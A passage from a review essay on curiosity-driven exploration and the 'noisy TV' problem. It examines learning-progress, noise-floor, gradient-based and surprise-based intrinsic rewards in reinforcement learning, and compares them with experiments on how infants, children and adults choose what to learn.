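1. It acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step it records the observation, the action and the dynamics model's log error in a short queue, from which the oldest entries drop out.
2. It updates both networks. The dynamics model trains on stored experience. The error model trains on the queue, which contains errors made before this update.
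3. It acts for another round of steps. At each one, its reward is the log error that it would have expected from the old dynamics model minus the log error that the new one makes.

The agent gets no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. Once the error model has learned the errors for both the leaf and the wall, the agent gets no reward for turning from the leaf to the wall, because the model predicts the wall's earlier error when the agent faces the wall.

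To see why static earns about zero, suppose the dynamics model has learned the average picture on a noisy screen and can't improve. Its mean squared error is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5, depending on the frame, so the logarithm of the error is 1.10, 1.39 or 1.61. The error model can't predict which frame will come next, so it learns to predict the average log error, 1.36. The rewards are then 0.27, −0.02 and −0.24, which average to zero. If the agent is instead learning to predict what it sees in a corridor, and an update cuts its error there from 4 to 2, it earns ln 4 − ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

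When the reward is the drop in the logarithm of the error, halving an error earns 0.69 whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.0004 to 0.0002. The agent can therefore earn as much by refining an already excellent prediction as by making a poor one usable. The reward also depends on the noise that remains after learning, which would cancel out if the reward were the drop in the error itself. Removing one unit of learnable error earns 2.4 if the remaining noise is 0.1, but only 0.22 if it is 4, so the agent has a reason to learn first in less noisy places, even if there is as much to learn in noisier ones.

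A less obvious problem is that the agent can be penalized for encountering something new. Suppose the error model has trained only on familiar rooms and predicts an error of 0.1, but the agent opens a door onto a scene that it predicts with an error of 4. The reward is ln 0.1 − ln 4, or about −3.7. The agent gets a negative reward for its first look at a place where it has a great deal to learn, and a positive one only if it stays long enough to improve its predictions. In practice the penalty may be brief. When Hou and colleagues ran the method on Montezuma's Revenge, the intrinsic reward rose sharply as the agent entered a region it had never seen.

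### How it performed

Hou and colleagues first tested their reward on the handwritten digits that Pathak and colleagues had used to test disagreement, with one predictable transition and one random one. The reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts predicted variance, took about 400 steps to reach zero reward for both, and its rewards for the two transitions differed until then. Episodic Novelty through Temporal Distance (EDT), which rewards observations that are far from anything in the agent's memory of the current episode, kept giving more reward for the random digits.

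The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent's view changed to a random photograph when it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the version without noise, EDT visited the most, 1,276, according to the paper's own figures, although *Beyond Noisy-TVs* states that Learning Progress Monitoring did best there too. Learning Progress Monitoring's reported average over all three versions, 1,347.6, implies that it visited about 1,269 places without noise, nearly as many as EDT.

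Resisting noise had a greater drawback in a car-in-a-valley task. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
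| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME (another novelty bonus) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring ranked fifth of seven without noise and first with noise. Its 6-point lead over the ensemble with noise could easily be luck, because scores across the five runs had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Its lead over the Intrinsic Curiosity Module is far too large to be luck.

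The researchers report that their method did best in four of six Atari games in which an idle action again brought up random photographs. This noise lowered the method's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, while EME, which had the best score in Space Invaders without the noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, without added noise, the method began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million.

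Together these results answer the doubt raised in 2017 by showing that an agent can measure learning progress from raw images. Hou and colleagues report that this takes about as much computation as the aleatoric mapping agent and much less than an ensemble. The agent usually explores better than other agents in noisy tests, but in quiet ones it is often no better and sometimes worse.

### Does the reward track information gain?

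Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem, from which they conclude that their reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain. It concerns an idealised version of the reward:

reward = E[log MSE(θ)] − log MSE(θ*)

Here MSE(θ) is the mean squared error that a model with parameters θ makes on some data D. E averages over the agent's beliefs about θ before it saw the data, and θ* is the value that fits the data best. The theorem assumes that the probability of the data depends on θ only through this error:

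log p(D|θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant

The proof has four steps:

1. Under this assumption, the reward equals 1/c times the difference between log p(D|θ*) and the average of log p(D|θ) over the old beliefs.
2. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the average over the old beliefs is at most log p(D).
3. Since θ* fits best, log p(D|θ*) is at least as large as the average of log p(D|θ) over the new beliefs.
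4. The reward is therefore at least 1/c times the average over the new beliefs minus log p(D), and that difference is the information gain.

The reward is therefore at least the information gain divided by c. Under a further condition on the likelihood, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

"Monotone" ought to mean that more information always brings more reward, and a lower bound doesn't imply that. Take c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, and compare two agents:

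- **Two hypotheses.** The first agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the data, one has an error of 1 and the other an error of 10,000. The agent gains 1.0 bits of information and its reward is ½ × log₂ 10,000, or 6.6.
- **Four hypotheses.** The second agent considers four hypotheses equally likely. One has an error of 1 and the other three have errors of 100. The agent gains 1.8 bits and its reward is ¾ × log₂ 100, or 5.0.

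Both rewards satisfy the theorem, but the second agent received less reward even though it learned more. Once the data have ruled out a hypothesis, further evidence against it adds almost no information but still increases the reward. The guarantee also weakens as data accumulate. With normally distributed errors, c is half the number of observations, so for 100 observations the theorem guarantees only a fiftieth of the information gain.

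The idealised reward also differs from the one the agent receives. The idealised reward can never be negative, but the agent's reward for static was negative on two frames out of three in the example above. The theorem averages over the agent's beliefs about θ, while the error model averages over recent observations.

A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. The simpler alternative is to keep a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on the new observation. According to the proof, the reward from this alternative could be negative even though the agent has gained information, but the proof's example requires some θ that fits the data better than θ*. Hou and colleagues say that in practice θ* is the best fit, in which case no such θ exists. The simpler version's reward might even be steadier on static. If the old and new models both predict the same average picture,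 they make the same error on every frame, so the reward is zero each time instead of only on average. Hou and colleagues didn't test their method against this simpler version, so their experiments don't show how much the error model contributes.

The theorem connects a fall in log error with learning. Its most important result for a noisy television is that the two are zero together, so an agent with nothing left to learn from the noise gets no reward. Calling the fall a "monotone indicator" of learning implies that a larger fall always means more learning, which the theorem doesn't show, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

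### Rewarding the progress still to be made

*Curiosity-Critic* begins with a more ambitious reward, the total fall in error on everything the agent has seen so far. To compute it directly, the agent would have to run its model over its entire history at every step. But for any one observation, the falls from successive updates add up, and the values in between cancel. What remains is the error when the agent made the observation minus the error at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so it uses an estimate of the noise floor:

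reward = present error − estimated noise floor

A small network called the critic learns to make the estimate from the world model's error just after each update. This method rewards the improvement still available, whereas Learning Progress Monitoring rewards the improvement already made. An agent therefore earns the most when it has just entered a learnable room, before it has learned anything there.

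The test took place on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half had its own fixed image of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half showed a new random image on every visit. The agent started on the random side, next to the border, and moved one cell at a time for 35,000 steps. The score was the world model's final error on the fixed images, averaged over five runs. Without information about an image, the best prediction is mid-grey, which is off by 0.5 on every pixel and gives an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. This is also the lowest average error possible in the random half.

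| Reward | Final error on fixed images | Late steps spent in fixed half |
|---|---|---|
| Present error minus true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step improvement on the same image | 2.94 | 32% |
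| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on the image | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error went to the random half and learned nothing. The agent that compared its errors on the same image before and after an update did worse than a random walk. The paper attributes this to the variability of single samples, but the arithmetic above suggests that much of this reward is prediction error on a smaller scale, which would be a simpler explanation.

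Curiosity-Critic clearly did best among the methods that didn't know the true noise floor. The reason is less clear, because agents that spent more time in the fixed half didn't always learn more. The lookup-table version spent only 32% of its late steps there and came second, behind the neural version, while the agent that counted visits spent 59% there and learned very little. According to the paper, counting visits wastes time in the random half, but that agent spent less time there than the random walk did. The world model trained on one image at a time and never went back over old ones, so the order of the visits may have mattered as much as their number.

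Noise is also unusually easy to estimate in the grid. Once the world model predicts mid-grey, its error on random images is 7.07 in every frame and cell, so the critic has only one number to learn for half the world. Its estimate was within 5% of that number after 400 steps. Over roughly the first 500 steps, its estimate for the fixed images also rose, because the world model hadn't learned them yet, then fell as the model improved. But the critic, like an aleatoric mapping agent, could mistake a pattern that took much longer to learn for noise. The paper leaves larger environments to future work and excludes ensembles because they require more than one world model.

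### Progress in the weights

A model can train for a long time before its predictions improve, and a measure based on errors records no progress in the meantime. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, therefore look for learning in the model's weights instead. Each observation has a gradient, which gives the direction and strength with which it pushes each weight. Momentum is a running average of past gradients. The reward measures how far the two overlap:

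reward = (1/√d) Σ |gᵢ × mᵢ / sᵢ|

where gᵢ is the new observation's push on weight i, mᵢ is the momentum for that weight, sᵢ corrects for the fact that some weights receive much larger pushes than others, and d is the number of weights.

For a single weight with s = 1, if a learnable pattern pushes the weight by +1 every time, its momentum and the reward both approach 1. If static pushes it by +1 or −1 at random, the pushes mostly cancel. When the momentum is a running average in which each new push counts for a thousandth, it stays around 0.02 in either direction, so the reward is about 0.02.

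That example treats the pattern and the static separately. If the agent sees them equally often and both affect the same weight, the momentum is about 0.5, and the agent earns 0.5 for a frame of static, the same as for a frame of the pattern. The absolute value in the formula ignores the direction of the push because Blad and colleagues want observations that oppose the current trend to count as well.

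This may explain their results with noisy labels. They trained an image classifier and let an agent choose which of four groups the next picture would come from. In one group the labels were always correct. In the others, the environment drew a new label at random from two, three or four possibilities every time it showed a picture, so up to 75% of the labels were noise. An agent that sought prediction error spent most of its effort on the noisiest group. The agent with the new reward avoided that trap but didn't prefer what it could learn. It divided its time almost evenly among the groups and learned about as well as an agent that chose at random.

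In another test, the researchers scrambled the labels once and kept them fixed, so the classifier could in principle memorise them all. The agent first chose the groups on which the classifier was improving fastest, even when another group had a higher error. This order was sensible, but the classifier again learned no faster than with random choices.

Blad and colleagues' reward was more useful in a maze. In a simple grid game, an agent had to pass through two to six rooms, opening the doors between them, and the game rewarded it only for reaching the goal. The agent could see only what lay in front of it, so whenever it turned, it saw something it couldn't have predicted from its last view. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module rewards prediction error, so an agent using it kept earning reward by turning, and with six rooms it did hardly any better than an agent with no curiosity. When Blad and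 colleagues replaced only the module's prediction error with their own reward, the agent still solved the six-room maze.

A model with a memory could learn what lies behind the agent, so nothing in this maze is random in the way static is. What lies behind the agent is unpredictable only for a model that works from the last view alone. The agent was right to lose interest only because its own model couldn't have made better predictions.

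Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't include a case where learning continues while the error stays flat, even though such cases were their main reason for looking at the weights. They also didn't run Learning Progress Monitoring in the maze, saying that its second network would have made the comparison less direct.

### Error above the expected level

The robot system DySCOVER also learns how much error to expect, but uses the result the other way round. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, wanted simulated robot arms to train their own vision by choosing how to move. One part of the reward is the error that the robot's vision model makes when it compresses and reconstructs the current camera image. The other part comes from a world model that predicts the effect of each movement:

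reward = max(0, ln(present error) − ln(expected error))

Learning Progress Monitoring pays when the present error is below its expected level, and this formula pays when it is above it. With the numbers used earlier:

| Situation | Expected error | Present error | Learning Progress Monitoring | DySCOVER, predictive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction that has just improved | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
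| An unfamiliar scene | 0.1 | 4 | −3.7 | 3.7 |
| Static | about 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 0 on average | 0.07 on average |

DySCOVER therefore rewards surprise, adjusted for how surprising similar moments usually are. Zarifis and colleagues added the adjustment because large movements cause large prediction errors. When the reward was the raw error, the robot made bigger and jerkier movements, many of which did little to improve its vision model.

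After 10 million steps, the researchers tested each vision model on 3,000 images from random positions of the arm. Adding the raw prediction error to the reward of a robot that sought only images it reconstructed badly reduced the reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the adjusted version reduced it by 14.5%. When they put objects in front of the arm, the robot with the adjusted reward moved them more often and further, and its vision model reconstructed them better. The predictive part of the reward often rose while an object was moving.

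So a form of surprise can direct a learner to useful experience, which is consistent with how well raw surprise worked in Atari games with little noise. But the reward is highest when something unexpected begins, and it fades as the robot comes to expect errors of that size, whether or not it has learned to predict the event. Zarifis and colleagues did not put a source of noise in front of the arm. By the calculation above, static would keep earning a small reward, because the formula includes frames with larger errors than expected and leaves out those with smaller ones.

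## Infants and adults who choose what they can learn

Psychologists have to infer a person's reward from what the person looks at, which activities they choose and when they stop, whereas an engineer chooses a curious program's reward and can read it in the code. Psychologists' studies mostly find that interest rises with learning, but some of their measures of learning are closely related to surprise.

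### Infants who look away

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of cartoon boxes. The front of each box kept rising and falling, sometimes revealing a toy and sometimes nothing. The chance of a toy ranged from 0 to 100% across boxes, and each animation usually ran until the infant had looked away for a full second.

For every reveal, the researchers calculated the surprisal for an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence and began with a uniform prior. Such a learner predicts the toy with probability

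p(toy) = (times the toy has appeared + 1) / (reveals so far + 2)

After ten appearances in a row, an eleventh has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.13 bits, while an empty box has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at around 1.25 bits (a probability of 42%).

The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant. It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy popping out of each.

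Infants who wanted only surprisal would have kept watching after the empty box, so the result counts against the simplest surprise-seeking account. It doesn't directly support a learning account, though, because the empty box is also the more informative event. It gives the ideal learner 0.55 bits about how often the toy appears, compared with 0.005 bits for an eleventh appearance. It also leaves about as much to learn, since the expected information gain from the next reveal is about 0.05 bits in both cases. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very improbable event may be a sign that the sequence is unlearnable, or may take too much effort to process, and their data fit both explanations.

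### Why an inverted U settles little

If we plot interest instead of looking away, the U becomes an inverted U, which psychologists have found in several settings. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) describes a 1976 study in which infants attended most to sounds that differed moderately from familiar ones, and a 2009 study in which adults were most curious about trivia questions when they were moderately confident of the answer. The learning-progress account predicts this curve because it favours tasks of intermediate difficulty.

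Other definitions also predict an inverted U. Expected surprisal is highest for a fair coin and falls to zero as the chance of heads nears 0 or 1, so someone who sought it would be most interested in a fair coin even if they knew every coin's bias and had nothing to learn. George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which holds that curiosity comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, also predicts a peak at intermediate confidence. So do older theories in which people seek a comfortable level of arousal.

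Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, show that one rational agent can produce an inverted U in one environment and a preference for novelty in another. Their derivation runs as follows:

1. The agent will meet some things again and will earn a reward if it responds to them correctly. Let p be the probability that it will meet a given thing.
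2. Its confidence c that it knows the right response grows with its exposure h to that thing, quickly at first and then more slowly: c = 1 − e^(−γh). The learning rate γ is high for things that are easy to learn.
3. The value of everything the agent knows is the sum of p × c over all the things it might meet.
4. The agent should explore whatever raises this value fastest. Differentiating with respect to h gives

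curiosity = γ × p × e^(−γh) = γ × p × (1 − c)

If past exposure says nothing about what the agent will meet next, p is a constant. Curiosity is then highest for things the agent has never seen, and falls steadily as confidence grows. If the things it has met most often are also the likeliest to return, p is proportional to h, and curiosity is proportional to

γh × e^(−γh) = −ln(1 − c) × (1 − c)

This is an inverted U with its peak at a confidence of 63%. With the constants set to 1, the two environments compare like this:

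| Confidence | Curiosity when the past says nothing about the future | Curiosity when familiar things return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who will normally care more about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town they have never visited. If they take a job in Kakamega, their curiosity should shift to the weather there.

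Pure noise has a learning rate of zero, so under the formula it arouses no curiosity in either environment, however novel it is. The agent prefers novel things only because it can learn most from them.

To test the theory, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 303 adults online and showed them 40 trivia questions. Participants rated their confidence and curiosity, and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Before participants decided which answers to reveal, the researchers told them how the ten questions in a final quiz would be chosen. The choice would be random for one group, but for the other it would favour questions they were already confident about, so that confidence predicted which answers they would need.

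Both groups' initial curiosity ratings formed an inverted U. How often the first group revealed answers also followed an inverted U, but it peaked near 50% confidence instead of 63%. The second group revealed answers most often when they were least confident. So the same questions can produce either pattern, depending on what people expect to need.

However, the quiz paid eight cents for each correct answer, so people may have revealed answers to earn money. Dubey and Griffiths count any search for information as curiosity, whatever its motive. Under a narrower definition that excludes searching for a reward, their experiment partly measures how people study for a test.

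### Infants who stay while they learn

Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, measured learning separately from surprise. According to the Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners*, eight-month-olds watched a series of shapes move to the corners of a screen. Each shape went to one corner more often than to the other three. An algorithm calculated how surprising each movement was, how predictable the sequence was, and how much could be learned from the movement about which corner was most common.

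Late in a sequence, an ideal learner is almost certain which corner is favoured, so a move to a different one is surprising but changes its beliefs very little, like a late flip of the mystery coin. Poli and colleagues found that all three quantities helped explain the infants' looking behaviour. According to the Donders Institute, the infants kept watching as long as there was still a lot to learn, and this mattered much more than surprise or predictability.

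This is better evidence for learning than the inverted U, but it concerns what an infant has just learned. An infant who stays after an informative event may expect to learn more, or may still be absorbing what happened.

*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) comes closer to testing expectation. It used many sequences in which the early events were the informative ones, and tested whether infants learned this and gave less weight to later events, which its title indicates they did. A follow-up, *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025), reports a correlation between infants' curiosity and their cognitive abilities in early childhood, but this doesn't show that curiosity caused the differences in ability.

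### Adults with an unlearnable option

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults a guessing game. On each turn, participants saw a cartoon monster from one of four families and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random, which made it something like a noisy television. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants chose which family to see on each of 250 more turns.

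The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal.

| Share of free turns | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest family | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Random family | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People told to learn spent about 92 of their 250 turns on the family in which there was nothing to learn, more than on any other. People given no goal spent about 59 turns on it, slightly fewer than they would have by choosing at random.

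The instructions seem to have led people into the noisy-TV problem, but their behaviour was more sensible than it looks, because they expected a test on the random family and nobody had told them it was random. Someone who had mastered the other three families also had no other family left in which to look for progress. Among the participants without a goal, the 52 who mastered all three learnable families also favoured the hardest of those three and the random family.

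To find out what drove the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person:

value of a family = a × (share of recent guesses correct) + b × (learning progress)

Learning progress was the difference between a person's success rates in the earlier and later parts of their last 15 guesses on that family. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either one alone for over 70% of people in each group.

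Some participants responded mainly to their success rate and preferred families where they made many errors. After about 80 turns, they moved increasingly to the random family, and only 35% of them mastered all three learnable families. Others, who responded mainly to progress, spent less time on the random family, and 64% of them mastered all three. This is what the theory of learning progress predicts, and it suggests that people who seek out errors can get stuck on noise, as programs do.

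The title overstates the findings, however. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 without a goal and 0.06 with one. The weights varied so widely that many must have been negative, meaning that many people moved away from families on which their results were changing. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) also notes that group averages can hide differences in why people explore.

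The measure also ignored whether performance was rising or falling. Luck alone makes the two success rates differ by about 14 percentage points on average for the random family, while the difference is zero for a family that someone always gets right. A person seeking progress by this measure would therefore have some reason to leave a mastered family for the random one.

In an earlier experiment, people's choices didn't follow their own sense of progress. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, let 52 adults choose among short games in which they pressed a key as moving dots crossed a line. People began with slow games and moved to faster ones. Most also tried the fastest, in which they caught only about 10% of the dots. After the session, participants who had chosen from 64 games replayed five of them, then rated how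 much they had improved at each and how much they still could. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, report that these ratings were unrelated to people's choices, which depended on difficulty and novelty.

This counts against the theory but does not refute it. People gave the ratings after they had finished choosing, and people may be poor judges of their own improvement. Baranes and colleagues suggest that participants wanted both to know the full range of games and to get better at them. Trying an impossible game can serve the first aim, since one attempt is enough to learn that it is impossible.

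### Hide and seek

Poli and colleagues replaced the ratings with a calculation. In their 2022 experiment, 55 adults played hide and seek with three cartoon characters. A character went behind a long hedge, the participant clicked where they thought it would reappear, and the game showed where it was. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that rarely moved. Another's were tightly clustered around a spot that often moved, and the third was in between. Participants could switch characters whenever they liked and got no reward for guessing well.

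The researchers defined learning progress as the fall in prediction error from one turn to the next. When progress was one standard deviation higher, people were about 12% less likely to switch characters. When they switched, they preferred characters they had played with less and characters that offered more expected progress. Novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, but the effect of novelty faded as the game went on. People's predictions did not improve for the noisy character, which they liked least.

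These results fit the theory well, but the formula for expected progress causes a problem:

expected progress = latest error − expected next error

After each turn, the model moves its expected error a fraction α of the way towards the latest error. Substituting this into the formula gives

expected progress = (1 − α) × (latest error − error expected beforehand)

This measures surprise. DySCOVER's reward likewise depends on how far an error exceeds the expected error. Suppose a player usually misses by 10 units, then misses by 30, and α is 0.2. The expected error rises to 14 and the expected progress is 16, even if the large miss was pure noise. The experiment therefore can't show whether people returned to a character because they expected to learn or because it had surprised them more than usual last time. Luck could also affect the result about staying, because a bad guess followed by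 a good one counts as progress whether or not the player learned anything.

In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), the same group repeated the task with 87 four-year-olds. The group again found that novelty and expected progress guided which character children chose next, while the size of the error did not predict when children left a character. The children's guesses did not improve on average, but those whose guesses did improve were more likely to stay with a character when they were making progress. The paper's text reports the same tendency for the others, but the coefficient it gives has the opposite sign.

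### Separating surprise from expected learning

Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2020), in *Quantifying Curiosity*, measured curiosity in a task where surprise and expected learning often conflict. Participants watched miners dig in one of two mines and find either gold or rocks. One mine contained gold more often than the other. On 30% of turns, a bandit secretly stole any gold and left rocks. After each turn, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

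Suppose a participant already knows that a poor mine produces gold 30% of the time when the bandit stays away. The bandit stays away with probability 0.7, so gold has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and carries 2.3 bits of surprisal. Finding gold also proves that the bandit did not come, which leaves nothing more to learn about the cause. Rocks carry only 0.3 bits of surprisal, but they leave the participant unsure whether the mine or the bandit was responsible, and finding out would provide 0.96 bits of information. The participant should therefore be more curious after finding gold if curiosity follows surprisal, but more curious after finding rocks if it follows expected information gain.

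Liquin and colleagues used a Bayesian model to calculate these quantities on every turn for 101 adults in one experiment and 99 in another. They measured surprise as prediction error. Taken one at a time, the measures explained the following shares of the variation in curiosity:

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain about the mine | 31% | 22% |
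| Expected information gain about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Prediction error, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Prediction error, allowing for the bandit | 0.1% | 5%, in the opposite direction |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |

The two kinds of expected information gain together explained 32.5% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. Adding surprise and uncertainty about the mine raised this only to 33% and 31%. Surprise made a small contribution of its own, which would make sense if it sometimes triggers curiosity but is not its goal.

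Part of this result was almost guaranteed, because people are unlikely to be curious about a question when they have just learned the answer from the gold. The task also can't separate uncertainty about the bandit from expected learning about it, since the answer would remove all the uncertainty. The more informative finding is that curiosity also rose with how much the answer would reveal about the mine.

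Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2021), in *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity*, adapted the task for 55 children aged five to nine and compared them with 55 adults. Candy machines replaced the mines, and a squirrel that either added or stole candy replaced the bandit. Participants chose the machines themselves and rated their curiosity by picking one of four pictures of a raised hand, with a larger hand meaning more curiosity.

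Expected information gain was again the best single predictor of curiosity in both groups, though it predicted curiosity about twice as strongly in adults. With the other measures held constant, adults' curiosity was related almost solely to expected information gain. Children were also more curious when they were less certain how well a machine worked, and when the outcome was *less* surprising. Liquin and colleagues suggest that children may like to confirm what they already believe. They also warn that the model may describe children's learning less well than adults', in which case it would miscalculate children's surprise and expected learning.

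Few of these experiments distinguish how much people expect to learn from how fast they expect to learn it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) finds that people are no less curious about an answer when they expect it to take more effort. If curiosity depended on the speed of learning, people should have been less curious about slower answers, so the result fits expected information gain better than learning progress.

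## Adults who keep returning to a random region

Choosing a cartoon monster takes one click and gives an immediate result, whereas exploring a building or a city takes many steps, most of which bring no reward. To study this longer exploration, Modirshanechi and colleagues built a maze of pictures that contained a counterpart of the noisy television. Their results, published in September 2025, suggest that adults keep returning to a source of randomness, though the reason is less clear.

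### A maze of pictures

The maze had 61 states. Each appeared on screen as a picture with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk usually led to another picture.

| Kind of state | Number | What the three disks did |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 6 | One led a step closer to the goals, one led to a trap, and one did nothing, except on the fourth picture, where it led into the random region |
| Trap | 2 | Two led to a trap and one led back to the start of the path |
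| Random region | 50 | Two led to another picture in the region, chosen at random, and one led back to the fourth path picture |
| Goal | 3 | Reaching a goal ended the episode |

Participants knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs and that they had to reach a goal five times. They did not know how many pictures there were or how the disks connected them, and the researchers told them only that the maze might be deterministic or random. The last step of the path almost always led to the same goal, with a chance of about one in 100 million of reaching either of the others, so in practice each participant could reach only one. The researchers chose that goal's value at random for each participant.

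The researchers analysed data from 57 of the 63 people who took part. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

The random region is like the television with a remote control in the machines' maze. Each click on a random disk yields about 5.6 bits of surprisal, no matter how often a person has clicked it before, and no picture there leads directly to a goal.

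### What each kind of curiosity predicts

In their supplement, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents for each of three intrinsic rewards: novelty, surprisal, and information gain about where the disks lead. These agents had perfect memories and ignored money. In the first episode, the median information-seeker reached the goal in 57 actions, the median novelty-seeker in 68 and the median surprise-seeker in 74, while agents that clicked at random needed 236. All three kinds of curious agent headed for the random region at this stage, so a first visit there does not show which reward an agent is seeking.

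The groups diverged over the next four episodes, as information-seekers spent less and less time in the region and novelty-seekers and surprise-seekers spent more. In the fifth episode, over half of the surprise-seekers were still in the maze when the researchers stopped the simulation after 3,000 actions.

The random region is also large, which is why novelty-seekers return to it. Suppose an agent has spent half its steps on the six path pictures and half on the region's fifty random pictures, and has seen the pictures within each group equally often. Each path picture then makes up a twelfth of its experience and has a novelty of 3.6 bits, while each random picture makes up a hundredth and has a novelty of 6.6 bits. Fifty pictures in a fixed order would be just as novel. The experiment had no large fixed-order region for comparison, so the time people spent among the random pictures can't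 show by itself whether the randomness or the number of pictures attracted them.

### What people did

During the first episode, people learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random region. From the first half of the episode to the second, the share of time they spent in traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about as much.

After finding a goal, the adults could return to it or look for a better one. When the goal was worth less, they searched longer and spent more of their time in the random region. The correlation between the goal's value and the time in the region was about −0.5.

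In the 2-franc group, the searches did not get shorter. The researchers correlated search length with episode number for each person and calculated a Bayes factor of 1/3.7, meaning that the data were 3.7 times as probable if the average correlation was zero as if it was not. This is moderate evidence, based on four episodes per person. The 95% confidence interval, −0.20 to 0.37, includes a slight decline but excludes the decline among the simulated information-seekers, whose correlations averaged −0.57 on one measure of searching and −0.39 on the other.

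People might have kept wandering because they were lost. To check this, the researchers gave each participant a sheet with the pictures of the path and the traps, one picture from the random region and one that had not been in the maze, and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the path correctly, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. Another 28% connected the random picture to the fourth path picture, and half of those people had never made that move, so they must have inferred the connection. Nobody connected the fourth path picture to the one from outside the maze.

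Most people therefore knew the way to the goal. But the test included only one of the fifty random pictures, so it doesn't show whether they understood that the region was random throughout or that it contained no goal.

### Why novelty won

The researchers then fitted four models to the choices of two-thirds of the participants and tested each model on the rest. All four models included money as a reward. Three also had an intrinsic reward, which was novelty in one, information gain in another and surprisal in the third.

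The model that used novelty as its reward fit most people's choices best, followed by the one that used information gain. The novelty model also fit best within each of the three groups. It predicted over 40% of choices in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. The three curiosity models each had 27 adjustable parameters and differed only in the reward, so the novelty model's better fit wasn't due to greater flexibility.

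The information-gain model did worse in the model comparison even though it allowed for forgetting, which could have kept an information-seeker returning to the random region. If older tries lose a tenth of their weight each time an agent tries a disk again, its count for that disk never exceeds 10, so it always has something to relearn.

However, the information-seeking model counted only what people learned about where the disks lead. People who were curious about the pictures would also have gained information from seeing each of the fifty for the first time. On that reading, the novelty model partly captured information that the information-seeking model left out.

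Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the models as tools for summarising thousands of choices, and say they can't confidently claim that novelty-seeking is the process people actually use. The ranking also doesn't favour the view that curiosity seeks surprise, because surprisal did worse than information gain.

### Looking for a better prize

Participants who had found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep searching. Finding the 4-franc goal in the second episode and returning to it each time would have earned them 8 francs more, and clicking took only time. The random region was also a sensible place to look. After 100 random draws from fifty pictures, a person will on average have missed about seven of them, and the median participant took fewer than 100 actions per episode. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that continuing to search was rational for this group, and say only that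 they explored the random region too much.

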